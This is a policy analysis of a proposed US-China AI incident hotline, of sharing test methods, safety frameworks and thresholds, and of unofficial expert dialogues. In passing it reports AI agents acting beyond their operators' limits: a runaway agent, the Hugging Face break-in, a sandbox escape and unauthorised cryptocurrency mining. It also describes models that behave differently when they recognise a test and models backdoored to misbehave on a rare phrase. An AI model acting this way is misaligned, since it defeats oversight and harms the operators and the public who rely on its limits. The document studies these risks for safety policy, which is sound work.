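Ruhl published his case for an AI incidents hotline in June 2024, a few weeks after the Geneva talks. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published more detailed plans after the Beijing summit of May 2026. Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department could run the American end with technical help from CAISI. The department has a new Bureau of Emerging Threats and decades of experience with the nuclear centre. China's Foreign Ministry would be the natural counterpart, with support from CAC. Alternatively, CAC could lead, which would put the technical experts directly on the line.

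Karson and Koh want a voluntary channel for sharing technical facts that commits neither government to anything further. They want civilians to run it, because governments tend to cut military contacts first when relations sour. They also want it used regularly between emergencies. The two governments' September announcement fits the voluntary, technical part of this plan well. However, a voluntary channel is also the kind most exposed to the problem in the example above, since a government that has made no commitment can always say that its silence doesn't mean anything.

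They would also exclude disputes over who was responsible for an attack, and refer openly hostile acts by states to other channels. This is sensible, because the warning to Moscow in 2016 shows the risk of using a technical line to make an accusation. But the most valuable message a government could send through the channel is "this was ours, and it was an accident", which is also a statement about responsibility. Perhaps officials could let each government use the channel to admit responsibility and explain its own systems' behaviour, but require it to make accusations through its embassy.

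*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a second IAPS proposal, by Godek and Elmgren, was published in the month of the New York talks and puts the channel inside a larger standing body. The two governments would use that body to agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that include technical officials and people from industry. The model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. Godek and Elmgren think the two countries can keep such talks going if the meetings are regular, the subject stays narrow and each side gets something practical from them.

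Reviews after an incident, which the simpler plan lacks, would let the two governments find out whether an alert had been accurate. That is the only way either could learn how far to trust the next one. But the larger body would take longer to build and would have more parts for a government to suspend. Godek and Elmgren would leave military AI in the physical world to the existing defence links. An alert about a stray autonomous drone would therefore still depend on the telephone that Wei declined to answer, unless the planned military memorandum provides something better.

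In May, developers and officials discussed a division of labour that could help to limit the channel's work. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides for a workshop at the US standards institute, distinguishes the continuous exchange of safety knowledge among many parties from a formal report to one designated authority. The regular dialogue can handle the continuous exchange. Only urgent notices need a line staffed day and night, and that line is cheaper to keep open if it carries little else.

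Freeman and McFarland worry about staff turnover and suggest a non-political coordinator for China, attached to the National Security Council, who would stay on when administrations change. The State Department lost its technology envoy in 2025, along with the dialogue that office had helped to lead, which supports their case. The coordinator might be most useful to the channel by keeping the contact list current on both sides.

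### Exercises

No published exercise from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested an AI incident channel between Washington and Beijing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes the closest one, which imagined artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, in Chinese hands. Participants played American agencies such as the CIA and the State Department, as well as foreign governments, including China's. Acting on incomplete information, they struggled to work out how to verify intelligence and what response would be proportionate. An alert from the other government is meant to ease both problems, though players would still have had to decide whether to believe it.

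In July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington ran a war game for members of two House committees and their staff, in which China launched AI-backed cyberattacks on American infrastructure during a crisis over Taiwan (Defense One, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*, 2026). The attacks in that game were deliberate. A more useful scenario for the channel would give players evidence that fits both a Chinese operation and a Chinese company's test that got out of control.

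*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in each of which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members facing a simulated AI crisis. American and Chinese officials could each run such a session at home first, to find out who would insist on being consulted before an alert went out and how long the consultation took.

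A joint exercise could then start with just two duty officers, one sending the other a notice of an imaginary incident at an unexpected hour. The Washington–Moscow hotline owed much of its reliability to the test messages its operators sent each other every hour. Both governments would learn more about the channel by timing the acknowledgement than from another statement that the channel existed.

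## What the two sides could tell each other about their models

An alert about a runaway agent has to arrive within hours, but most of what the two governments could usefully tell each other about AI is less urgent, such as how to test a model for hacking skill or what went wrong in last year's accidents. This information exchange, which includes Bessent's proposed exchange of testing practices, deals more with methods than events, so it can wait for scheduled meetings.

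American AI companies already use the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about flaws in their models, signs of attempts to steal or tamper with them, and dangerous abilities they have found. In its slides for NIST's May workshop, the forum advises against arrangements in which routine sharing accidentally triggers a duty to report. Washington and Beijing would need a similar rule, so that an engineer could describe an old failure at a meeting without the other side treating it as a formal notice.

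Governments also have spies, which makes sharing information harder for them than for companies. Chow reported that in July Jeannette Chu, formerly the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, defended dialogue by asking whether the United States wanted to lose the ability to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Chinese officials can read that remark too, and they will want to know what else the Americans could do with anything they are told. American officials will have the same concern about China.

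### Research on cooperation between rivals

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines the risks of rivals working together in four areas of safety research. Cooperation might advance dangerous AI everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets about other technology, or give the rival a chance to plant something harmful. In the paper's assessment, verification and shared protocols are easier for rivals to cooperate on than shared infrastructure and evaluations.

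Verification means using technical tools to check a claim, for example a developer's claim that it used no more computing power to train a model than it declared. It need not reveal much beyond the claim. Bucknall and colleagues compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, whose members may fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. The main danger is that one partner builds a hidden flaw into the tools so that it can fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people to find flaws.

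Protocols are written procedures, such as a definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting model weights. They mostly record what both sides already know, so neither reveals much by agreeing on them. Shared infrastructure, such as a computing cluster for safety research, is riskier because people can also use it to build more capable models.

Evaluations are tests that measure what a model can do. Sharing a test for false or biased answers helps a rival little, but sharing one for hacking or weapons skills helps more, partly because testers need special techniques to draw out everything a model can do. These elicitation techniques can also improve the model. Bucknall and colleagues cite the instruction to "think step by step", which greatly improved models' performance on many tasks and which some developers later built into their systems. A numerical test of a dangerous ability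 also gives anyone who wants that ability a score to aim for.

These are reasoned judgements rather than experimental results, and they date from a year before Mythos. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement by scientists from several countries, is more optimistic. It cites the same paper but lists risk evaluations among the areas where rivals can both benefit, and compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete but share safety information. The comparison works well for methods but less well for the contents of a weapons test, because those could help an attacker, whereas a finding about metal fatigue would not. The two groups may disagree less than it seems, since a government can explain how it designs a test and still keep the questions secret.

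### Five kinds of information

The table sorts what the two governments could exchange by what the receiver would gain and whether it could check what it was told.

| Information | Gain in safety | Other gains for the receiver | Can the receiver check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts of past incidents | Warning of failures its own models may share | Knowledge of the sender's weak points, if the sender has not fixed them | Partly, where a victim or outside investigator has records |
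| Software flaws | A chance to repair its own systems | A way into the sender's systems until everyone installs the fix | Yes, by trying the flaw |
| Testing methods | Better tests of its own models | Techniques that also make models more capable | Yes, by running the test |
| Danger thresholds | Some idea of when the sender would hold back a model | Knowledge of what the sender fears and can measure | Hardly, because it cannot see whether the sender obeys them |
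| Safeguards | Ideas for protecting its own models | Hints on how to get round the sender's | Only for models it can use |

Past incidents are the easiest subject to start with. OpenAI has already let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and the team connected with Alibaba published its own account of the agent that mined cryptocurrency. In a closed meeting, engineers could add details that published accounts tend to leave out, such as why the monitoring missed the first signs.

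They could also borrow the definition of an "SI control incident" from NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents, including notifying the government and sharing information publicly. It defines such an incident as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits their operator set. This covers both the OpenAI and Alibaba cases but excludes an agent that is obeying a hacker. The agencies put no restriction on circulating the document, so Chinese officials are free to use it. But the American government is still working out how to share information about incidents at home. After the May workshop, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists this as future work.

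Information about software flaws is much harder to share, as the PHP case showed. American agencies have a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for spying. Since 2021 Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours. Each government therefore has good reason to expect the other to exploit any flaw it is told about. They could perhaps agree on how to publicise a fix once it is ready, so that hospitals and banks in both countries install it quickly.

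Much of what the two governments might say about testing methods is already public. In early 2026 the US standards institute, NIST, asked for comments on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its draft advice on automated tests. An official exchange would add more if both sides tested the same model and compared results. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 24 percent in an American and British test on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 hacking tasks. A Chinese laboratory could run the same tasks on the model. If it got a much lower score, it would learn that its testers were missing some of the model's ability, without being told how to find the rest.

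The White House is willing to share little about danger thresholds. It finalised a voluntary framework for testing new models in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The public does not know which models the framework covers or where the thresholds lie, and Trump's June order lets officials classify the tests that decide this, as Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported. American officials can hardly give Beijing figures that they withhold from smaller American laboratories. The framework is also supposed to include nondisclosure terms, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), so officials may not be allowed to pass on what companies tell them.

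The framework also leaves out open models, sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Z.ai and several other leading Chinese developers release their weights, so the American thresholds would not cover the models Washington most needs to discuss with Beijing. A threshold stated in words might still be possible, such as a rule that developers should hold back any model that could guide a person with basic training through making a known pathogen. The World Internet Conference recommends setting such thresholds before deployment where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, so the principle has support among Chinese experts.

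The United States set a precedent for sharing safeguards in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues recount that early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and that Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had them too. A developer could similarly explain that it screens requests with a separate filter, and where in the system the filter sits. But revealing the filter's exact rules would help an attacker get round it.

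American safeguards would be of limited use to Chinese developers who release their weights, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its filters. Advice on keeping dangerous material out of the training data might help them more. Outsiders would also find it difficult to check whether a developer uses the safeguards it describes. They can try to get past the safeguards on a model the company sells, but they cannot see how the company runs its models internally. For example, OpenAI's filters were off in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

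### The bodies that would do the exchanging

On the American side, the work would naturally fall to the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI. By October it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with the president's preferred term. Its parent institute, NIST, lists only Chinese models among its single-model assessments for 2026: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

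The Kimi K3 test shows how much detail the centre publishes. The centre and Britain's AI Security Institute released the results of their joint work on 23 July, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched the model. One task was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

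The testers switched off the safeguards on the American closed models to measure their full capabilities. Chinese testers cannot do this because they have at most the versions on public sale. Washington can therefore check Beijing's claims about Chinese models far better than Beijing can check Washington's claims about American ones, and it does not need a dialogue to learn what a released Chinese model can do. It would gain more from hearing about models that Chinese developers have not yet released and about failures inside their laboratories.

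Even with open weights, though, some claims about a model cannot be checked. In November, committees of the House of Representatives warned in a joint report that Chinese models can behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss (House Homeland Security Committee (2026)). For example, a developer could train a model to misbehave only when its input contains a rare phrase, and the model would pass any test that did not include the phrase. The committees were arguing against Chinese models, but the problem applies to models from any country.

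Chinese officials have their own reasons to be wary of the American centre. NIST's earlier *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* judged DeepSeek's models to be behind American ones in security, cost and adoption, and the last two are commercial questions. The National Security Agency (NSA) helped to write the October practices and now has its own Super Intelligence Security Center, so a Chinese engineer who answered a question from CAISSI would have to assume that the NSA would see the answer.

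China has no single equivalent of CAISSI. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared in early 2025, presents itself as the counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, but it is a network of existing institutions. Several bodies do parts of the job:

- **The Shanghai AI Laboratory** does the testing closest to the American kind. In July 2025 it reported that none of the models it had examined had crossed its "red lines" for unacceptable risk. For biology and chemistry, it could not rule out that most had passed the lower "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings.
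- **The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT)**, a think tank under the industry ministry, runs a safety benchmark for models and organises voluntary commitments by companies.
- **The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance**, Zeng Yi's institute, conducts research and works with foreign experts, as it did on the World Internet Conference's report.
- **The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)** has the legal power. Companies must test public chatbots against a bank of at least 2,000 questions and file the results with the regulator. The questions mainly cover political content, discrimination and similar risks, so they reveal little about whether a model can help make a virus.

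The laboratory with the most relevant skills and the body with authority over companies are therefore separate, so Beijing would probably have to send both. According to China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), the Tsinghua researcher Sun Chenghao has proposed regular discussions between officials and technical experts, which he expects to require coordination among several departments. He named AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control over agents as the shared risks.

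The Americans are used to exchanging testing methods with friendlier governments. CAISI founded an international network of government testers in 2024. Its ten members include Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, but not China. NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* lists the members' agreed practices and open questions about automated testing. Chinese testers could begin by writing their own answers to the open questions.

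### Where the developers' safety frameworks overlap

Leading American developers publish frameworks that describe which abilities would make a model dangerous and how they would respond. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covered mostly the same risks, plus harmful manipulation of people. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had formal thresholds for weapons and for AI that can do AI research, but monitored cyberattacks without a formal threshold.

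The closest Chinese text is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published in July 2025. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent inspections of AI companies, cites it. The framework covers biology, chemistry, hacking, large-scale persuasion and loss of control, so it overlaps with the American frameworks on nearly every major danger. Its yellow and red lines also resemble OpenAI's two levels, "high" and "critical".

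The frameworks differ more in who has promised to follow them. In the American ones, each company states what it intends to do with its own models, though it can rewrite its framework. The Shanghai text is a template that other developers may adopt. Seventeen Chinese companies signed CAICT's safety commitments in December 2024, but these are general promises, such as testing models for risks and protecting data, and they set no thresholds for particular abilities. At the 2024 Seoul summit, Z.ai, then called Zhipu, also joined American companies in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which they promised to publish their own frameworks.

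Bucknall and colleagues count such frameworks among the protocols that rivals can work on together, and the overlap supports their view. Officials could start by comparing the biology sections, where the companies' concerns are most alike. OpenAI and Anthropic both ask whether a model would give real help to someone with only basic scientific training. If the Shanghai AI Laboratory agreed with them on what "real help" meant, the two countries would have a common standard even if each kept its own tests.

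### Example: a test for dangerous biological knowledge

Suppose CAISI has a 300-question test about laboratory work with viruses and wants Chinese developers to test their models for the same ability before release. The US government has a strong interest in this because many of those models will have open weights.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from early 2025, scored 38.6 percent on a virology test, compared with a human average of 22.6 percent. The figures come from a Chinese translation, published by 虎嗅网 in September 2026, of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. A high score does not prove that a model can help someone make a weapon, because answering questions is easier than growing a virus.

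Researchers therefore also measure uplift, the increase in people's success rate when they can use a model. In a simple study, one group attempts a harmless laboratory task with the model's help and another with only the internet. If 30 out of 100 people succeed with the model and 20 without it, the uplift is 10 percentage points. The American centre has published draft guidance on such studies and is taking comments until 22 February 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). A Chinese laboratory could send comments without waiting for the official dialogue.

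CAISSI could hand over some parts of its test safely and would have to keep others:

| Part of the test | Hand it over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the study and method of scoring | Yes | Much of it is public, and it contains no dangerous biology. |
| A few harmless sample questions | Yes | They show how difficult the questions are and in what style to write them. |
| Average score of human experts | Yes | Chinese testers need it to interpret a model's score. |
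| Detailed list of topics | Only in general terms | A precise list would show which steps in making a weapon are hardest. |
| The 300 questions and their answers | No | The answers could help a weapon-maker, and a model that had trained on them would get a misleadingly high score. |
| Elicitation techniques | No | They could make a rival's models more capable at other tasks too. |
| Scores of unreleased American models | No | They would show how far ahead American developers are. |
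| Scores of released Chinese open-weight models | Yes | Anyone can test these models, and the developer can use the warning for its next one. |

Chinese officials might not believe a bad score from a test they had never seen, particularly if the score gave American companies a commercial advantage. To address this, a Chinese team could write its own 300 questions to the shared design. Each side would then run its own test on the same five open-weight models, and the two sides would exchange only the total scores. If both tests ranked the models in roughly the same order, each side would have some evidence that the other's test measured something real. If the rankings were very different, the testers would know that at least one test was faulty, and they could discuss the design without revealing any questions.

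Unreleased models need another method, because their developers will not give a rival the weights. Bucknall and colleagues point to early trials of secure computing environments that keep the test data private. In principle, a Chinese developer could load its model into such a system, CAISI could load its questions, and the system would reveal only the total score. CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds tools for analysing data without revealing it. But both governments would have to trust the system, and each would suspect the other of tampering with it. For now, Chinese developers would learn more by testing their models against a Chinese set of questions before release, when they can still decide to keep the weights private.

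## Unofficial expert dialogues before the summit

American and Chinese experts had been discussing AI accidents for years before Bessent proposed a notification mechanism. They met in Track Two talks and Track 1.5 talks, which serving officials also join in a private capacity. These meetings continued during the gap of more than two years between the official talks in Geneva and New York.

### How the talks work

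Usually an American and a Chinese think tank or university run a dialogue series together, and each picks its own team. Foundations pay for much of the work. The Berggruen Institute and Minderoo, the foundation of the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest, funded the talks between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Some funders have closer links to Beijing. The Hong Kong foundation CUSEF supports a dialogue that covers AI and nuclear security, organised by the Grandview Institute, a Chinese think tank, and Inter Mediate, a British mediation group. CUSEF's founder, Tung Chee-hwa, was Hong Kong's first leader under Chinese rule and later a vice chairman of China's top political advisory body.

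The conversations are normally off the record, though the organisers may publish a text that both teams have approved. Chris Meserole, who helped start the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, said in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025) that the teams published nothing for the first few years, which eased the pressure on the discussion. Before the early rounds, each side sent the other memos on how it thought AI systems could fail. Meserole considered these memos among the most useful things the teams did. A government that thinks its rival does not understand the dangers has a reason to skip safety precautions itself, and the memos showed each team that the other understood the dangers.

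Both teams also work through invented crises. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed many of the scenarios, wrote them so that players could not tell which country had caused the accident. In later games she put Americans and Chinese on the same team.

A separate dialogue series used a scenario close to the problem an incident channel would face. In it, a weapon from one imaginary country kills a pilot from another, and the first country has to show that an algorithm was at fault. A former senior American official told DefenseScoop (*Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, 2024) that the players soon saw nobody would believe this unless the two militaries had already done a great deal of work on safety standards and openness about their systems. The official said the exercise persuaded the Chinese participants that general principles were not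 enough.

Ideas reach governments mainly through personal contacts. Before that series met in Thailand in May 2024, the American team saw Pentagon officials and planned to see them again afterwards. One participant said former officials can talk to old colleagues and "basically debrief over a beer". On the Chinese side, in an interview for Feng (2026), *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing*, Wang Yiwei of Renmin University describes Track 1.5 talks as a way to pass assessments and workable proposals to decision-makers.

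Some organisers of unofficial dialogues also arrange meetings with officials on the same trip. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *NCUSCR Conducts U.S.-China Strategic Security Dialogue and Meetings with Senior Chinese Officials* describes one such trip in October 2025. Bessent gave his November speech on the AI talks at the committee's gala.

### The main series

| Series | Dates | Who takes part | Results |
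|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings and Tsinghua | Since October 2019, with 14 rounds by June 2026 | Former officials and specialists in technology and security | Three reports on AI terms and a joint paper on military AI |
| Talks that met in Thailand in 2024 | AI joined the agenda in about 2018 | Retired officers, former officials and other experts | Proposed standards for testing military AI |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Since 2023, with four meetings by July 2025 | Leading scientists from China and the West | A statement from each meeting |
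| Asia Society and the Chinese Communist Party's International Department (Track 1.5) | Since 2023, with a third round in August 2026 | Officials, scholars and business figures | The Chinese host's summary of the third round |
| National Committee's digital economy talks | Eighth round in October 2025 | Former officials and experts, including some from industry | A consensus agreement |

The Brookings–Tsinghua series began with a conversation at a forum in Beijing in July 2019. Brookings representatives asked Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired the Tsinghua centre, whether the two institutions could hold a dialogue on AI and national security. They held the first round that October. Colin Kahl, who ran Pentagon policy under Biden, later led the American team.

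The two teams soon found that they used the same words differently, so they compiled a glossary. They set out and compared the definitions that their governments' agencies had published, rather than looking for a compromise definition of each term. Dong Ting of the Tsinghua centre said the aim with a phrase like "meaningful human control" was to understand why the two sides defined it differently. The teams published the first terms in August 2024. Members of both delegations also wrote *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (Sisson), which Brookings published.

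The latest rounds moved closer to the subject of the official talks. In Dubai in November 2025, more than 30 people discussed how to rank AI risks by severity, according to Tsinghua CISS's report on the 13th round (2025). In Munich the following February, more than 40 people worked on terms related to loss of control and on the misuse of AI by non-state actors, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of U.S.-China Dialogue on AI* (2026). Three months later, both risks were under discussion for the leaders' summit in Beijing.

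The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together scientists rather than former diplomats. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* lists among the participants Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, also takes part. The group met near Oxford, in Beijing and in Venice before it gathered in Shanghai in July 2025. Its Beijing statement recommended "red lines" that AI developers should not cross.

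The Venice statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), is the most relevant to incidents. It calls on governments to prepare for AI emergencies and to support research into ways of checking developers' safety claims. Those requests go well beyond a telephone line between Washington and Beijing, but the statement addresses governments in general, and no particular ministry has to respond to it.

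Of the unofficial dialogues, the Asia Society's Track 1.5 talks have the best access to senior leaders. About 40 people, including Chinese officials and John Thornton, co-chair of the society's board, attended the round in Beijing on 25 August 2026, which covered cooperation on AI as well as trade. The day before, the American delegates met Wang Huning, China's top political adviser. According to Chinese state media, they told him that the two countries should guard against the risks of AI. Less than four weeks later, Bessent and He Lifeng discussed the subject in New York.

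Other exchanges are smaller or less public. Scott Singer also convenes Track Two talks, according to a biographical note in Singer and Munga (2026), *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Concordia AI in Beijing collects and translates experts' views to help foreign readers follow the Chinese debate.

Three American researchers also spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026, as they recount in Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), *Ahead of Beijing*. They spoke about loss of control at two conferences and met privately with researchers, officials and company representatives. Steven Kelly, a retired FBI agent, presented a method that he and his colleagues had adapted from intelligence work to spot early signs that an AI system is escaping control.

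### Between the September agreement and Shenzhen

The best-documented expert meeting of these weeks was a Brookings discussion in Washington on 6 October. It was not a Track Two session, since it was public and the three speakers China Daily quotes all came from American think tanks. They mainly discussed what a workable first stage of the official dialogue would look like.

Kyle Chan of Brookings recommended "selective sharing". The two governments would begin by sharing limited information about a few incidents, including some already in the news, and gradually share more. They would not have to negotiate detailed disclosure rules first.

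Two researchers at the Tsinghua centre had put more emphasis on rules. On 24 September, the day before the White House announced the agreement, Zhou Bo told China Daily that a crisis mechanism should set clear conditions for when one side contacts the other. Sun Chenghao wanted the governments to settle which incidents require notification and which departments are responsible.

Chan's approach suits the regular dialogue, because officials can learn a lot from discussing the Hugging Face break-in without agreeing on anything beforehand. It is less suitable for emergencies, because a duty officer who discovers a runaway agent needs to know whether to call, and discussions of old cases will not settle that. The two governments could start the discussions while they negotiate the conditions for calling.

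Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment hoped for something between cooperation and "unbridled competition". He proposed technical exchanges on how to evaluate the risk of losing control of a model and how to test models that may behave differently once they recognise a test. He also asked how developers can build sandboxes that really contain their models, which OpenAI had failed to do in July.

Sheehan calls this approach "parallel", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Each country would adopt safety measures for its own reasons and tell the other what works, without demanding a concession. This avoids the bargaining over chip controls that dominated the Geneva talks. But it cannot produce a duty to report incidents, because each government would accept that duty only if the other did.

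James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was not a suitable model at this stage. He said the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. Standards, principles and guidelines seemed more realistic to him.

Sheehan said the November talks could usefully produce a structured, continuing dialogue and some way to communicate about fast-moving incidents that cross borders. Chan thought both were feasible. He stressed that the talks had to be official, because Chinese institutions need a "green light from the top" before they can engage.

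No joint statement or draft protocol on AI incidents appears to have come out of unofficial talks between the September agreement and the Shenzhen summit. The experts may have met without announcing it, as the Brookings and Tsinghua teams did in their early years. The most detailed proposals in circulation came from IAPS, an American think tank, and no Chinese institution had endorsed them. Brookings scheduled a public follow-up, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), for four days after the leaders met.

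### Whether the talks influence governments

An American at the Thailand meeting told DefenseScoop that without Track Two, AI would probably not have been among the results of the Biden–Xi summit in November 2023. The participant said the subject was so complicated that officials on both sides first had to become comfortable recommending it to their leaders. This is plausible, but the participant was anonymous and had an obvious interest in crediting the dialogues.

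The claim is easier to test on the 2024 statement about nuclear weapons. In April 2024, Brookings reported that its team and Tsinghua's had agreed that humans, not AI systems, must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* also recommends this principle as an early goal for official talks. Biden and Xi endorsed the principle in Lima, Peru, in November 2024. In January 2025, Kahl said that the dialogue's members were proud of this. Forrest, whose foundation had helped pay for the expert talks, traced the leaders' agreement to the experts' glossary.

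The glossary cannot have started the official negotiations. Sullivan has said that the official statement took more than a year to negotiate, so officials must have begun by the autumn of 2023, months before the experts published either their glossary or their agreement on nuclear decisions. The United States had also committed to human control in its 2022 nuclear strategy. American officials therefore did not need to get the idea from Track Two, and the principle is obvious enough that experts and officials could have reached it separately.

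The experts are more likely to have influenced Beijing. Their private meetings had begun four years before the official negotiation, and Fu Ying knew the Foreign Ministry from having worked there. She or her colleagues could have told Chinese officials that the Americans were serious and that accepting the principle would require little of China. An account by a Chinese official who changed position after such a briefing would be good evidence. So would an unusual phrase in the leaders' statement that had appeared earlier only in the experts' drafts. Neither seems to be public, so the documented facts are that the experts reached public agreement first, that they had contacts in both governments, and that the official text resembles theirs.

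The case that these dialogues influenced the incident channel is weaker. The Brookings roadmap did suggest sharing information on AI incidents and near misses. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, called for stronger "communication channels regarding major AI incidents" in an essay written before the Beijing summit (in Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*). That month, researchers at Fudan University also cited a Brookings analysis that recommended working channels for incident notification and crisis communication. So experts in both countries already knew of the idea when Bessent proposed it.

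Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of IAPS then proposed a voluntary channel much like the one in the September texts. But American officials had already told reporters on 10 May that they wanted a "channel of communication" on AI, and Elmgren and Koh published their plan only after the summit later that week. The governments also did not adopt one of the plan's more distinctive suggestions, that the State Department lead. Hotlines are a standard remedy for misunderstandings between rivals, and Mythos and the Hugging Face break-in gave officials their own reasons to want one.

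The change of president probably reduced the experts' influence in Washington. Kahl served under Biden, and Ryan Hass and David Edelman, who also take part in the Brookings talks, worked in the Obama White House. They probably had fewer former colleagues to brief in the new administration, whose lead official on the AI talks had publicly objected to foreign advice on regulation. The April visitors may have had more influence, since Kelly had served twice on the National Security Council staff. But Kelly and colleagues write that while they were still in China, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Bessent was already working on AI risks.

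The experts have more plausibly helped with preparation. Officials who need to define loss of control for a notification threshold can start from terms the two teams have already compared, and ask people who know where the Chinese and English meanings differ. Sun proposes that, before either government takes a position, experts also discuss whether the rule on human control should cover powerful weapons other than nuclear ones.

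### Objections to the talks

Many of the Chinese participants are not independent of their government. A Communist Party department co-hosts the Asia Society talks, and scholars at Chinese universities cannot safely stray far from official policy. The American participants know this. The former official who spoke to DefenseScoop assumed that someone at every meeting was there to collect information on the Americans, and did not mind, because an intelligence report is a fast way to get a message to Beijing.

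This reply is convincing if the purpose of the dialogues is to pass messages, but less so when experts present their agreement as the judgement of two independent scientific communities. If a Chinese scholar accepts human control over nuclear weapons, the Americans learn that Beijing probably tolerates the position. That is useful to know, but they cannot treat the scholar's agreement as an independent judgement.

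Chinese participants still disagree with each other and, mildly, with official actions. In the 2025 Brookings discussion, Lu Chuanying of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies doubted that current methods would lead to AI as capable as people, while Xiao said the question was fiercely debated in China. An article that Xiao published through Tsinghua CISS in September 2026 criticised both governments' policies as contradictory. It described a Chinese agency's warning about a "backdoor" in Anthropic's Claude as part of a worrying pattern of reciprocal actions that could undermine the renewed dialogue.

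Agreement among experts also binds nobody. Edelman argues in a Brookings podcast that this helps governments, because they can adopt or reject an idea and deny any connection with the people who proposed it. Serving officials also have no time for hundred-hour discussions, so they rely on outsiders to explore the options. This is a fair defence of Track Two as a source of ideas, but even an excellent shared glossary gives no assurance about how either government would act in an emergency, including whether it would answer the other's call.

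The experts do not always agree. During one discussion of acceptable error rates for weapons, a Chinese official proposed 75 percent safety. When the Americans objected to a 25 percent risk of an accident, the official asked what the harm would be: "One dead American?" The former American official who told the story thought the remark might have been a joke. Schneider also noted that the United States had published policies on military AI, while the Americans were still waiting for comparable Chinese documents. This makes it harder for the American team to tell whether its counterparts are describing Chinese policy or only what they would like it to be.

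IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* warns that participants in these talks might also spread knowledge of how to build dangerous systems, or reveal how capable a country's or developer's AI is. It recommends choosing useful topics that are unlikely to lead to either. This precaution matters more for company engineers than for retired diplomats, who have fewer technical secrets to reveal.

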